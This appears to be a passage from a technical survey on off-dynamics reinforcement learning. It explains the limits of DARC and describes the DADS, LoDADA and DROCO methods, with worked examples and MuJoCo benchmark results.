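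The correction prepares a policy for one target. In a small archery example, the source is an outdoor range with wind that usually blows from the left, and the target is an indoor range without wind. DARC learns to aim straight ahead, which is correct indoors. A robust learner would have to prepare for every wind in its uncertainty set, but DARC does not protect against those winds.

#### Transitions the source never produces

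DARC's theory assumes full support, meaning that every transition with positive probability in the target also has positive probability in the source. If a target transition is missing from the source, its correction would be infinite, and there would be no source sample to apply it to.

In the two-state example, the original environment can serve as the source, with a target that sends the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1. In the source, the agent always stays in the good state. The correction for staying is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for both actions, so it changes no decision. DARC also cannot learn what to do in the bad state, because that state never appears in the source data. The target episodes contain that information, but DARC uses them only to train the classifiers.

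Full support isn't sufficient either. If the target's downward probability in the chain is 0.9, each downward move receives a correction of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and a complete descent receives 11.8, the logarithm of the ratio of 127,000. The correction measures the mismatch exactly, but the agent can't control the coin, so training in the source still almost never reaches the bottom.

Transitions missing from the source do no harm if a good policy never encounters them. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their obstacle task violates the full-support assumption, because the robot can bounce off the obstacle only in the target. DARC still succeeds because the best policy is to run away from the obstacle.

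Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, study the case where the source lacks transitions that matter. They prove that the gap between a policy's source and target performance then has an extra term, which depends on the target values of the states that the source fails to reach. Their algorithm, DADS, modifies the source data before applying DARC's correction.

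- **Skewing** picks source transitions with probability proportional to (P_target/P_source)^(1/(1+μ)), where μ sets how close the result stays to the source. With μ = 1, a transition ten times rarer in the target gets a relative weight of 0.32. Skewing only reweights existing samples.
- **MixUp** creates synthetic transitions by averaging a source transition and a target transition: λ times the first plus 1 − λ times the second, applied to the state, action, reward and next state alike.

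MixUp can therefore produce samples that the source could not. Much of the new information is target data, because about a third of the random draws of λ are below 0.1, and the synthetic transition is then more than 90 per cent target. The averages in between may be physically impossible. A point halfway between driving straight and spinning may violate the laws of motion, and in the two-state example an average of the states has no meaning.

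Le Pham Van and colleagues tested four MuJoCo robots with large, medium or small overlap between the source and target noise. DARC's performance dropped sharply as the overlap shrank. DADS beat DARC on most tasks and surpassed ordinary learning in the target in 6 of the 12 settings. Removing MixUp hurt DADS most at medium and small overlap, which is consistent with the synthetic samples filling gaps in the source.

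### Adapting from fixed datasets

Later methods use a large source dataset and a small target dataset, and collect no new episodes in either environment. In *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Yang and Xu (2026) observe that two environments may agree in some regions of the state space and differ in others. Their method, LoDADA, groups similar next states into clusters, typically 30 or 50 for walking robots. A separate classifier in each cluster estimates how far the source and target differ there. The method keeps 90 per cent of the source transitions in clusters with small differences, 80 per cent in the middle group and 70 per cent where differences are large. It also gives closely matching transitions more weight in training and keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the target data.

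The main tests use a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. In the target, gravity or friction is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its normal value. A score of 100 corresponds to the performance of an expert trained in the target.

| Method | Total score over 32 tasks | Average per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQL, a standard offline algorithm, on the merged data | 894.82 | 28.0 |
| DmC, the best earlier method | 1,045.00 | 32.7 |
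| LoDADA | 1,207.05 | 37.7 |

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With gravity five times normal, LoDADA scored 71 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but only about 9 on Walker2d and Hopper. When Xia and colleagues added different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data, LoDADA's total score was 29.3 per cent higher than the next-best method's, which suggests local comparisons are useful. Performance declined noticeably when only 10 to 20 per cent of the target data remained.

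LoDADA builds its clusters from target data and discards source transitions that lie far from them. It may therefore discard the only records of a rare state if that state is missing from the target data and unlike the states in it. A state that occurs once in a million target transitions has about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 5,000.

Xia and colleagues criticise robust MDPs as overly conservative because they assume no access to target data. The criticism is fair when the target is known and will stay the same. Otherwise, a policy fitted to one target may be fragile. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*. They adapted a Hopper policy to its target with an existing filtering method, IGDF, and then restricted the robot's joints at test time. Its score fell by 40.9 per cent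 under a medium restriction and by 72.4 per cent under a hard one. The declines were larger with only a tenth of the target data.

#### Preparing for a second change

Qiao and colleagues designed DROCO to handle both the difference between source and target and a later change in the target. It applies an ordinary backup to target data and a cautious one to source data. In theory, the cautious backup replaces each observed next state with the worst state within a distance ε of it.

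The DROCO paper presents its backup as equivalent to a worst case over a Wasserstein set, which limits the average distance that Nature moves probability. The equivalence does not hold in general. It fails in Lu and colleagues' example if the two states are at distance 1 and ε = 0.1. The Wasserstein set then lets Nature send the agent to the bad state with probability 0.1, since the average distance moved is 0.1. But no other state lies within 0.1 of the good one, so DROCO's backup changes nothing and values every policy at 3, although the best robust value is 2.79. The backup protects against small shifts in every outcome but not against a rare large one. The paper's guarantee for later changes, also stated in terms of Wasserstein distance, fails in the same example.

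The practical version trains several models on the target data and uses the lowest value among their predicted next states. In a nearly deterministic simulator, their predictions differ mainly because target data are scarce. More data would bring the predictions closer together and make the method less conservative, even though the environment could change just as much after training.

In the unchanged target, DROCO scored a total of 1,105.2 over 16 datasets, compared with 969.8 for OTDF, the best earlier method. The next table shows how much the scores fell on HalfCheetah when Qiao and colleagues changed the target at test time.

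| Change at test time | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted joints, easy level | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Altered body shape, easy level | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Worst nearby next state, largest scale | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

OTDF started with a higher score than DROCO (79.6 against 67.4), but DROCO scored higher after every change in the table. Qiao and colleagues plausibly attribute its larger loss under altered body shapes to the source data, which contained restricted joints but no altered bodies. The last row is the closest to a worst-case test, because an attack moves each next state to the neighbour with the lowest estimated value. However, the attack minimises this value only one step ahead, so an adversary that planned over the whole episode could do more damage.
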